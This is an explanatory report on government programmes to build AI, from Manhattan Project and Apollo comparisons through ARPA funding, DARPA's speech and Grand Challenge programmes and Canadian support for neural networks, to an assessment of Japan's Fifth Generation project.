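# Government programmes to build advanced AI: their history, results and effects

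## What is a national AI programme, and why are the Manhattan Project and Apollo the models for it?

A national AI programme is a government-funded effort with a stated goal in artificial intelligence, its own budget and central planning. Central planning sets these programmes apart from ordinary research spending. A science agency that funds whatever computer scientists propose is not running an AI programme, even if it pays for a great deal of AI research. Japan, the United States and Britain all ran national AI programmes in the 1980s, and since 2024 some advisers have urged the United States to start a much larger one.

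The newest proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies, officials and researchers define AGI differently, so any claim that it is close depends on the definition used.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They often measure it in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. More compute requires more chips, data centres and electricity, so proposals for a national programme often resemble plans for public works.

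A frontier company is a firm that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

### Three roles of the state

A government can fund researchers who largely choose their own problems, which is called investigator-led funding. It can direct work by setting a target and timetable and organising people to meet them. It can also buy or own what the work produces. These roles often overlap, and the American effort to build an atomic bomb went through all of them in about four years.

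According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, university scientists did most of the American work on uranium in 1939 and 1940, chiefly with money from private foundations. The federal government made its first payment in February 1940, giving $6,000 for experiments that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were already running at Columbia University.

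The government began to direct the work in earnest in late 1941. Vannevar Bush, who led President Roosevelt's new science office, appointed programme chiefs, divided the possible routes to a bomb among them and set engineers to plan for production. In the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction, and the scientists moved into a supporting role. By 1945 the government owned the factories, the towns around them and the bombs.

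### Why people reach for these two examples

The Manhattan Project is now a common comparison in AI policy. A congressional advisory commission used it in 2024 when recommending an AGI programme, and Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is the better model. They describe the bomb project as a classified military effort with a single intended use, and Apollo as a public, civilian effort whose technology had many uses. "Manhattan-style" has therefore come to mean secret, concentrated and state-controlled, while "Apollo-style" means public and civilian, with a declared goal and deadline and contractors doing most of the work.

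American officials and politicians cited the Manhattan Project as a model long before the AI debate. In April 1961 NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, told President Kennedy that catching up with the Soviet Union in space might take a crash effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 2009 members of the House of Representatives proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", which the House rejected by 256 votes to 172.

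Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that people who make such appeals tend to cite the atomic bomb and overlook the organisation that started the work on it. Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development ran dozens of wartime programmes in weapons and medicine, including one on atomic fission.

### The two projects side by side

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service study, gives the most useful comparison of spending. The workforce figures below come from Fehner and Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2012) and NASA's history *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*.

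| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fear of a German bomb, then American entry into the war | Soviet launch of the first human into space |
| Goal | An atomic bomb in time for use in the war | A landing on the Moon and safe return before 1970 |
| Dates | 1942–1946 | Fiscal years 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
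| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | 130,000 | About 433,000 across all of NASA's work |
| Who did the work | Industrial contractors and universities under Army command | Industrial contractors and universities under a civilian agency |
| Openness | Secret, even from most of Congress | Public, with the press at the launch pad |

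Conversions to today's money vary a good deal. A history on the Veterans Breakfast Club site puts the Manhattan Project at roughly $30–50 billion, depending on the method. For Apollo, The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That total is not comparable with Stine's $98 billion. It starts from a higher original cost, $25.8 billion, because it includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and it uses a price index for aerospace projects.

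Apollo's budget is also easy to confuse with NASA's. The Planetary Society puts NASA's spending between 1960 and 1973 at $49.4 billion, of which Apollo took a little over half. In fiscal year 1966, when spending peaked, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, according to Stine.

Chessen and Martell present 0.4% of GDP as each project's annual cost, but in Stine's figures it is the share in one peak year. Apollo's spending was already falling three years before the first landing.

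The workforce figures also count people at a single moment. People came and went, so more than 130,000 worked on the bomb over the life of the project. NASA's total includes people working on missions other than Apollo, and nine in ten of the people counted worked for private companies.

### What the bomb builders knew, and what they lacked

The discovery behind the atomic bomb came before any government programme. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split in two when struck by neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each split also released more neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with Szilard's help, wrote to Roosevelt that such a reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably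 working on them.

Whether anyone could build such a bomb remained unclear for years. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account from 1945, lists three questions that were open in the summer of 1940:

- whether a chain reaction would run under any circumstances
- whether anyone could separate the isotope uranium-235 on a large scale
- whether the builders could get materials that were pure enough, and in sufficient quantity

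Separation was the hardest of these. Uranium-235, the form that fissions readily, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Gosling notes that a single spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram. In May 1941 the *Report of the Uranium Committee*, from a scientific review led by the physicist Arthur Compton, warned that atomic bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". Two months later a British committee was more hopeful, estimating that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb might be ready in roughly two years. That estimate did much to persuade Bush and Roosevelt.

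Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December 1942, before any method of making bomb fuel had worked at the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, dealt with the uncertainty by paying for several methods at once. He built plants for two ways of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, added a third in 1944, and built reactors at Hanford in Washington state to make plutonium, an alternative fuel. He also skipped most of the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory. He told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building on 1 December 1942, one day before Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

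The haste was expensive. Magnet coils in the first electromagnetic separator shorted out, and Groves had to shut it down within weeks of its start. Stine gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and the final cost as $2.2 billion.

Private firms built and ran most of the plants. The engineering company Stone & Webster designed and built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman ran it. Many employees learned what they had been making only from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work. Gosling considers this secrecy an advantage for Groves, who could make decisions with little thought for peacetime politics. A programme that has to defend its budget every year must take politics into account.

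### What Apollo's planners knew, and what they lacked

NASA made a Moon landing one of its long-range goals in 1959, but President Eisenhower balked at the projected cost and left Apollo out of his last budget. Kennedy was still undecided in March 1961. On 12 April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and within days a failed American-backed invasion of Cuba further embarrassed Kennedy's government. Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that Kennedy then asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win.

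The Moon suited that request because the Soviet lead would matter little in a race to land there. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised Johnson that a landing needed a tenfold jump in performance over existing Soviet rockets. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May 1961.

The science behind Apollo was more settled than the science behind the bomb had been. A NASA working group under George Low had concluded in February 1961 that a safe Moon landing required "no invention or breakthrough". Engineers understood the physics of rockets and orbits, and Gagarin had shown that a person could survive a flight around the Earth.

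NASA still lacked a rocket big enough to reach the Moon, a place to launch it and an agreed way to get there. When Kennedy spoke, the country's only human spaceflight had been Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight on 5 May. According to a history published by NASA, the agency was not exactly sure how it could carry out the mission. Planners disagreed about whether to fly straight to the Moon or to join spacecraft together in orbit, and took more than a year after the speech to decide. Cost estimates in early 1961 ranged from Low's $7 billion to Dryden's $40 billion.

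NASA set the requirements and bought the hardware from contractors. *The Program Management Concept* lists Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and IBM among the main contractors for the Saturn V rocket, with more than 250 subcontractors below them. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966.

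Apollo was conducted in the open. Congress voted the money, and reporters watched the launches succeed or fail. Seamans, NASA's general manager for most of the 1960s, recalls in *Project Apollo* (2005) that failure was harder to hide at NASA than in most parts of government. He also puts Apollo at 32% of all federal research and development spending at its peak.

### Four features as a test

Stine compared the projects by their funding, the threat behind them, the clarity of the goal and who would use the result. Her last three criteria, together with the state of the science, give four questions to ask about any later programme presented as their successor.

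1. Can outsiders check whether the programme has reached its goal? The bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969. A goal of this kind also tells a government when to stop. NASA requested no Apollo money for 1974 on the ground that the programme had met its objectives.
2. Is the basic science known, so that the remaining work is mostly engineering? Apollo passes easily. The Manhattan Project passes less well, since Groves committed money to factories before Fermi had shown that a chain reaction would run. It is fairer to say that the physicists had a sound theory and good reasons to expect the experiment to succeed.
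3. Is there one dominant paymaster? The government paid for both projects and was the only customer. Neither the bomb nor the lunar lander had to find a buyer or compete on price.
4. Do the people in charge believe that delay would be dangerous? Urgency persuaded them to pay for rival methods at once and to accept overruns. The belief need not be correct. Germany, Gosling writes, was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

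These features do not guarantee success. The Soviet Union also tried to reach the Moon, with the same physics, a state budget and an equally visible goal. It built a lunar lander, but its giant N-1 rocket exploded. The features are more useful for showing where a comparison with the Manhattan Project or Apollo fails. A programme that lacks one of the four may still succeed, but the bomb and the Moon landing are little evidence that it will.

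After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, an average of $7 billion in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980. But Stine reports that people have generally judged the effort less successful than either Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Officials wanted diverse energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The threat was largely economic, and private companies and households would decide whether to buy the results.

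## How did ordinary public research funding build the field of AI?

Most of the public money that built the field of AI came through ordinary research grants and contracts rather than national AI programmes. The largest funder in the United States was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972. ARPA chose which laboratories to fund and, in the early years, let them choose most of their own problems. Canada spent less, but it funded some of the researchers whose work on neural networks led to today's AI models.

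### The first grants

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machines that could learn and reason. His fellow applicants included Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), a chapter of its study *Funding a Revolution*, describes the foundation's officers as sceptical and credits Shannon's reputation with winning them over. The foundation granted $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own employees.

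Some public money had already reached the field by the time the Dartmouth workshop met in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to present their work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. The Air Force had paid for almost all of that work through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up after the war. In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. They received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students.

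The companies soon withdrew from AI research. Around 1960 an internal report at IBM argued strongly against broad support for AI, although a few people there kept working on chess and checkers.

### ARPA's computing office

ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 and hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems interactively, when most computers ran numerical calculations in batches. He told the military that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. He defined useful work so broadly that for the first 10 to 15 years McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could pursue their research essentially without regard to immediate applications.

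The office worked differently from a science agency such as the National Science Foundation, which asked other scientists to rate proposals and spread modest grants among many individuals. The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) describes a much shorter process at ARPA. Programme managers, usually academics serving for two years, picked projects themselves and had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. They funded teams for several years at a time, so a graduate student could count on support through a doctorate.

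Most of ARPA's AI funding went to MIT, to the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University) and to Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1963. The Stanford Research Institute became a fourth centre from 1966. ARPA decided which groups would grow, so the funding was not purely investigator-led, but the researchers within those groups largely set the agenda. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider, later said that "good research comes from the researchers themselves rather than from the outside".

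The office spent $9 million on all kinds of computing in 1962 and $23 million in 1970, which were small sums compared with Apollo's. Its best-known project was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, chiefly to develop time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The National Research Council reports that about a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget, or about $770,000 a year, went to AI, with few specific objectives. Elsewhere in the same study, the Council reports that MIT's AI laboratory received only $1 million through Project MAC, but it doesn't give the period, so the AI share is uncertain.

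One of the most influential results of this funding was DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965 that worked out the likely structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements. NASA gave an early grant because it hoped to analyse samples on other planets, and ARPA later added money. The program took almost ten years to develop. It became a model for expert systems, which reason from rules taken from human specialists and were the leading form of applied AI in the 1980s.

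Public research funding also paid to train people in computer science. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. From 1973, federal agencies provided roughly 70% of the funding for university research in the field. Many research managers in industry told the National Research Council that educated students were the universities' most valuable product.

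### The turn to military relevance

ARPA's loose approach began to tighten in 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI its own budget line, so he had to defend it to the Pentagon and Congress. That November, amid protests over the Vietnam War and military influence on universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the Defense Department to research clearly connected to a specific military function.

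The restriction did not last long. Some programme managers expected only to have to reword their project descriptions, and the National Research Council believes they were often right. But the amendment and the mood behind it made defence research more short-term, and some basic computing research moved to the National Science Foundation. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. George Heilmeier, who came from industry to direct DARPA that year, put more weight on applications and formal management.

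In Britain, the pressure came from James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in AI, who surveyed the field for the country's science research council in 1973. He argued that its successes belonged to older disciplines, and he was especially harsh about robotics. Historians of AI usually link his report to the contraction of the field in British universities that followed.

The Lighthill report's influence in the United States is disputed. A Defense Department panel set up to review DARPA's AI work raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, maintained that the report had no effect in America.

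The American cuts are also easy to exaggerate. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. But DARPA now wanted interim reports and tangible results from the researchers there.

### Speech recognition, 1971 to 1997

Roberts's speech programme is an example of the new approach. In the 1950s Bell Laboratories had built machines that recognised single spoken digits. In 1971 Roberts decided to fund a system that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted it to have a vocabulary of 10,000 words and work for any speaker. His advisers reduced this to 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

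The programme therefore had a target and a timetable, like a small directed programme. After the five years, Carnegie Mellon's system, HARPY, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody could settle this because DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand how to test the systems. DARPA cancelled the second phase.

The most durable idea came from two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker. Most of their competitors tried to give the computer knowledge of English grammar, the speaker and the topic. The Bakers relied on statistics alone, using a technique called a hidden Markov model. It treats the spoken words as a hidden sequence that the computer has to infer from the sounds. For each possible sentence, the computer estimates two things:

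- how likely these sounds would be if someone had said that sentence
- how likely anyone is to say those words in that order

It multiplies the two probabilities and chooses the sentence with the highest product. People outside AI, including two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, contributed a good deal to the mathematics.

The Bakers took their speech recognition work to IBM in 1975. Their program there could handle 1,000 words but needed about an hour to decode one sentence. IBM kept investing in speech recognition after DARPA stopped. But the Bakers grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell simpler products, and they left in 1979. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and from 1986 DARPA gave the company a series of contracts.

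By then DARPA had returned to the subject through its ten-year computing plan of 1983. This time it agreed the tests with researchers in advance and held annual evaluations, in which outside groups such as AT&T and Cambridge University also took part. Successful techniques spread quickly to all the participants. Some critics thought the shared tests narrowed the range of methods people tried.

In 1997 Dragon released a program that took dictation at a natural pace, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a rival weeks later, and the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. Getting from the first DARPA programme to these products took 26 years and involved work at a university, IBM, an Exxon subsidiary and a start-up. It also required faster processors and cheaper memory, which the speech researchers did not produce.

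### Driverless vehicles and the Grand Challenges

DARPA tried using a prize to develop driverless vehicles. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but existing research vehicles were often very slow. DARPA announced that it would award the prize only for a vehicle that crossed the desert without human help in less than ten hours. In 2004 it barred teams from using any federal money to prepare.

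The figures below come from DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) and its report to Congress on the second race (DARPA, 2006).

| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, won by Stanford |
| Applications | 106 | 195 |
| Vehicles that qualified | 15, of which 2 withdrew before the start | 23 |
| Length of route | 142 miles | 132 miles |
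| Longest distance driven | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 were within ten hours |

In the first race the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck on an earth bank. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a third got tangled in some wire. Nineteen months later Stanford's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, finished in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's.

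Stanley carried laser range finders, a camera and a radar. Its software combined their readings into a map of where the vehicle could safely drive, and used the map to set its direction and speed. The team used machine learning, in which a program improves from data, for part of this work. DARPA noted that every vehicle in the race was mechanically capable of finishing at a relatively high speed, and concluded that the contest had mainly been about software.

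The second race cost DARPA about $7.8 million to run, plus the prize, but that low figure excludes both the teams' own spending and earlier public funding. Stanford's team had about 50 members and the backing of Volkswagen's research laboratory, a venture capital firm and other sponsors. Stanley's driving systems came from the Stanford AI laboratory, and the runner-up came from Carnegie Mellon, so the two fastest vehicles had roots in centres that ARPA had built up in the 1960s. DARPA credits the competition with the rapid improvement, and the timing supports this, but there was no comparable group of teams working without a prize to test the claim against.

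Military use came slowly. The truck maker Oshkosh, whose vehicle TerraMax finished fifth, had transferred some of its technology to an army supply truck by January 2006. But in late 2025, ten years after the date Congress had set, soldiers were still trying out off-road vehicles from a later DARPA programme. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents those trials as fulfilling the promise of the Grand Challenge after 20 years.

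Private companies brought driverless cars to the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

### Who paid for neural networks?

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strength of the connections, whereas an expert system follows rules people have written. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, but for decades most AI researchers expected little from them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on them, recalled that most people in the field had said neural networks would never work.

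Hinton joined the University of Toronto in 1987. Canada's main public funder of science and engineering research, NSERC, supported his work on neural networks from 1986 to 2017 and describes it as investigator-led. He also became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives money from the federal government, two provinces and private donors.

CIFAR's largest contribution was probably to bring scattered researchers together. In 2004 it accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a programme on how brains and machines learn. Early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The programme also started a summer school in 2005, with 28 participants.

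The public breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton's Toronto team won the ImageNet computer vision competition. According to the Medicine Hat News (2024), the team's technique identified images far better than any competitor's. Google bought Hinton's start-up a year later. Tomi Poutanen, a former student, told The Logic that Hinton and his students had taken 25 years to show that the theory could do something useful.

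Public and charitable money supported Hinton's line of research through the long period before it produced anything to sell. Companies made their largest contributions later. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017, and the frontier companies have paid for most of the compute that turned it into products. Companies also supported some of the earlier research, as LeCun did much of his early work on neural networks at Bell Laboratories.

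At a press conference reported in the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton said that Canada has less research money than the United States but spends it wisely, and that all the advances in neural networks came from curiosity-driven research, not from "throwing money at applied problems". Hinton benefited from the system he praises, and NSERC and CIFAR are describing their own success. One great success is also poor evidence about the average grant, because Canada, as any such system must, funded many scientists whose ideas led nowhere.

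Hinton could get grants without persuading most AI researchers that he was right. An official planning a national AI programme in 1990 would have asked those same researchers for advice, and so would have had little reason to choose neural networks. The Bakers' statistical method had also been well outside the mainstream of AI at Carnegie Mellon.

### The National Research Council's lessons

The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) reached similar conclusions before neural networks became highly profitable. One was that government and business supported different stages of the work. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s but cut them back when it became clear that basic research might not lead to products for more than a decade. Federal agencies kept funding the research, and companies spent heavily on developing and selling products once these looked feasible.

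Public funding also helped to develop ideas that began in industry. Ted Codd, a researcher at IBM, did the early work on relational databases, which store information in linked tables, but IBM saw them as a threat to the database products it already sold. The National Science Foundation and military agencies then paid for a working system at Berkeley, which helped to prove the idea and start a new industry. The council judged that government funding, on average, encourages private research spending more than it displaces it. Economists have since used statistics to try to settle the question.

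These judgements are based on selected cases, most of them successes. The council based its history of AI largely on published accounts and on interviews with the leaders of AI research centres, who had received much of the money. It acknowledged that quantifying the benefits was difficult, if not impossible, and that industry had developed the personal computer mostly by itself.

The council's other main lesson was that research often takes decades to lead to products, which makes it hard to tell halfway through whether a programme is working. It therefore advised governments to let managers change course as results come in, and to accept that a project can miss its target and still be useful. For example, DARPA's first speech programme ended with an argument about whether it had failed, and Dragon's dictation software reached customers 21 years later.

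## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project achieve, and how did other countries react?

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which ran from 1982 to 1993, was one of the first national AI programmes. It reached its main technical target, a computer that could perform 100 million steps of logical reasoning per second, but few people outside the project used its machines. Its announcement strongly influenced governments and companies abroad, which cited the Japanese plan when they set up their own programmes.

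### The plan of 1981

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project to Japanese and foreign computer scientists at a conference in Tokyo. Engineers divided earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of circuits. The fifth generation would use similar chips but process information differently. According to *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993), the new computers were meant to understand spoken instructions, imitate human reasoning and explain how they reached their conclusions.

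The idea came mainly from Kazuhiro Fuchi of MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory. The ministry's earlier computing projects had mostly helped Japanese firms catch up with IBM and other Western companies, but this one was to be original research. In his report on the project's final conference, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) quotes his own comment from a 1982 visit to Tokyo, that the project would refute accusations that Japan only exploited imported knowledge.

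In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with Fuchi as its research director. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, puts its research staff at 50 at first and 90 in 1989. Michard (1992) gives about 40 at the start and about 200 by 1992, including some foreign visitors. Most researchers were young engineers on loan for three years from eight companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba.

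The companies lent their engineers reluctantly and at the government's expense. MITI had proposed a budget twice as large, counting on contributions from industry, but the firms declined to pay. Cusumano suggests this was because the research had no immediate commercial use and because most of it took place in a shared laboratory, where no company could easily spend the money on its own plans or get ahead of the others in using the results. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

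The government therefore paid for everything. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. The yen was much weaker in the project's first years, so converting at each year's rate would give a lower dollar figure. The project cost far less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research over the same period.

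ICOT divided the work into three stages:

- From 1982 to 1984 it studied existing methods and built a workstation for its own researchers, the personal sequential inference machine (PSI).
- From 1985 to 1988 it connected groups of these workstations and worked out how to share a problem among them.
- From 1989 it built full-scale parallel inference machines and wrote demonstration programs for them.

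The final stage was due to end in 1991 but ran into 1992, and ICOT used another year for evaluation and improvements.

ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* presents this schedule as flexible, because managers planned and budgeted each stage only after seeing the results of the previous one. David Warren, a logic programming specialist at the University of Bristol, disagreed. He argued in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that MITI had put basic research into a framework better suited to industrial development, with the project's length, milestones and hardware fixed in advance. ICOT made some changes, such as replacing its original programming language and dropping a plan to develop new chips, but it kept to logic programming and specialised machines for all ten years.

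### Programming in logic

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the step-by-step instructions used in most programs, and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London developed the approach in the 1970s, and its best-known language is Prolog.

Suppose a programmer enters three facts and one rule:

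- Aiko is a parent of Taro.
- Aiko is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yumi.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y, and Y is a parent of Z.

A user then asks whether Aiko is a grandparent of Yumi. The computer applies the rule with Aiko as X and Yumi as Z, so it needs to find a child of Aiko who is also a parent of Yumi. It tries Taro, finds no fact that makes Taro a parent of Yumi, and goes back. Then it tries Ken, finds the third fact and answers yes. Each time the computer matches a question to a fact or a rule, it makes one logical inference. ICOT measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second.

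Logic programming appealed to Fuchi for two reasons. Expert systems already reasoned from rules, so logic seemed a natural choice of programming language for AI. It also seemed to suit parallel computers, in which many processors work on the same problem at once. In the example, one processor could test Taro while another tested Ken. ICOT originally planned a machine with about a thousand processors, at a time when ordinary computers carried out instructions one after another.

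Prolog's designers had made it for a single processor, so ICOT developed a new language called KL1. It grew out of a design by the ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda, in which each rule contains a test called a guard. Once a rule passes its guard, the program can commit to that rule and drop the alternatives. This makes it easier to run many processes side by side, because the computer never has to undo a choice. But it also removes Prolog's automatic search, so if the chosen rule doesn't lead to an answer, the program won't try the others unless the programmer has written out the search by hand.

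The choice of KL1 divided even the supporters of logic programming. Warren thought it was too low-level for most users, who also had to specify which parts of a program should run in parallel. He would have preferred a system that found these parts automatically, like the one his own group in Bristol was building. Ueda later acknowledged in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* that many people saw little connection between such languages and the rest of logic programming.

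The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was much more impressed. ICOT's researchers had written most of their operating system, about 133,000 lines of code, in KL1. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) took this as proof that logic could run a whole computer efficiently, which most computer scientists had doubted.

### Why ordinary computers caught up

ICOT wanted its final machine to perform 100 million inferences per second. Warren recalls that Prolog ran at 40,000 at best when the project began. The parallel inference machines passed the target in 1992, making them at least 2,500 times as fast. Warren called this a "quite remarkable" achievement, but noted that one inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog. Much of the gain came from using many processors, and Bibel reports that in some cases the speed rose almost in proportion to their number.

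Other computers were also getting faster. A specialised machine takes years to design and sells few copies, while makers of ordinary chips can spread their costs over a large market and keep releasing faster models. Suppose a special design is four times as fast as the ordinary chips of the day but takes four years to build. If ordinary chips double in speed every two years, they will have caught up by the time the machine is ready.

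Similarly, by 1992 ordinary processors ran logic programs at least as fast as ICOT's PSI workstations, according to Warren. He thought commercial parallel computers might also come close to ICOT's largest machines if someone adapted the software for them. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens (1992) of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States listed questions that the project had answered. One was whether special hardware made knowledge-based systems faster than general-purpose hardware did, and his answer was "NO". Bibel accepted that ordinary machines were ahead for the moment but was convinced that specialised ones would eventually matter.

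The special hardware also kept others from using ICOT's software, which ran only on ICOT's machines. MITI decided in 1992 to give the software away, and almost every foreign evaluator urged ICOT to adapt it to standard computers. ICOT spent two more years on this in a follow-on project that began in April 1993.

### The evaluations of 1992

ICOT held an evaluation workshop in Tokyo on 3 June 1992. Its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the expected foreign evaluators as scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Shapiro, one of the evaluators, compared the event to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more funding. This makes their praise somewhat less reliable and their criticisms more credible.

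Bibel's report is the most useful of these evaluations, because he explained how the verdict depends on the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Question | Bibel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's | Did the project meet the targets in the 1981 plan? | It met the core targets and dropped some less central ones |
| The journalist's | Did it meet public expectations? | It had a poor press abroad, partly because expectations had been exaggerated |
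| The economist's | What has it done for the economy? | Probably close to nothing so far, which would make it "a total failure" |
| The scientist's | What has changed compared with a world without the project? | Enough to make it "an outstanding success" |

Bibel judged the project by scientific standards. He thought it was too early to expect economic results from basic research, but predicted that they would probably be enormous in the long run. He admitted that he might seem biased, because he had sympathised with the project from the start and shared Fuchi's vision.

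Bibel's preferred question is a good one, but it is the hardest to answer because it requires an estimate of what the same researchers would have done without ICOT. He did not give one. He also asserted that logic speeds up the writing of software "by orders of magnitude", without comparing ICOT's programmers with a team using ordinary methods. Warren asked for such a comparison, as did Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar laboratory in Europe and suggested that ICOT try writing something as ordinary as a payroll program.

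The friendly evaluators largely agreed that ICOT had built the technology it set out to build but had not shown that anyone needed it. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire had expected to see some "actual use" by the end, by customers, computer manufacturers or other parts of computer science, and found little. Shapiro wrote that believers in logic programming had hoped to prove its superiority beyond doubt within ten years. ICOT's demonstrations, including programs for legal reasoning, chip design and molecular biology, had shown only that the approach was practical. Shapiro blamed this partly on the artificial setting, since the people who wrote the programs were not the ones who needed them.

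The American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe reached a similar conclusion a year later in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They put the machines' speed at 150 million inferences per second and called KL1 an excellent system for parallel logic programming. But Japanese computer manufacturers had become disenchanted because no customer had put the applications to use and the project relied on a kind of programming outside the mainstream.

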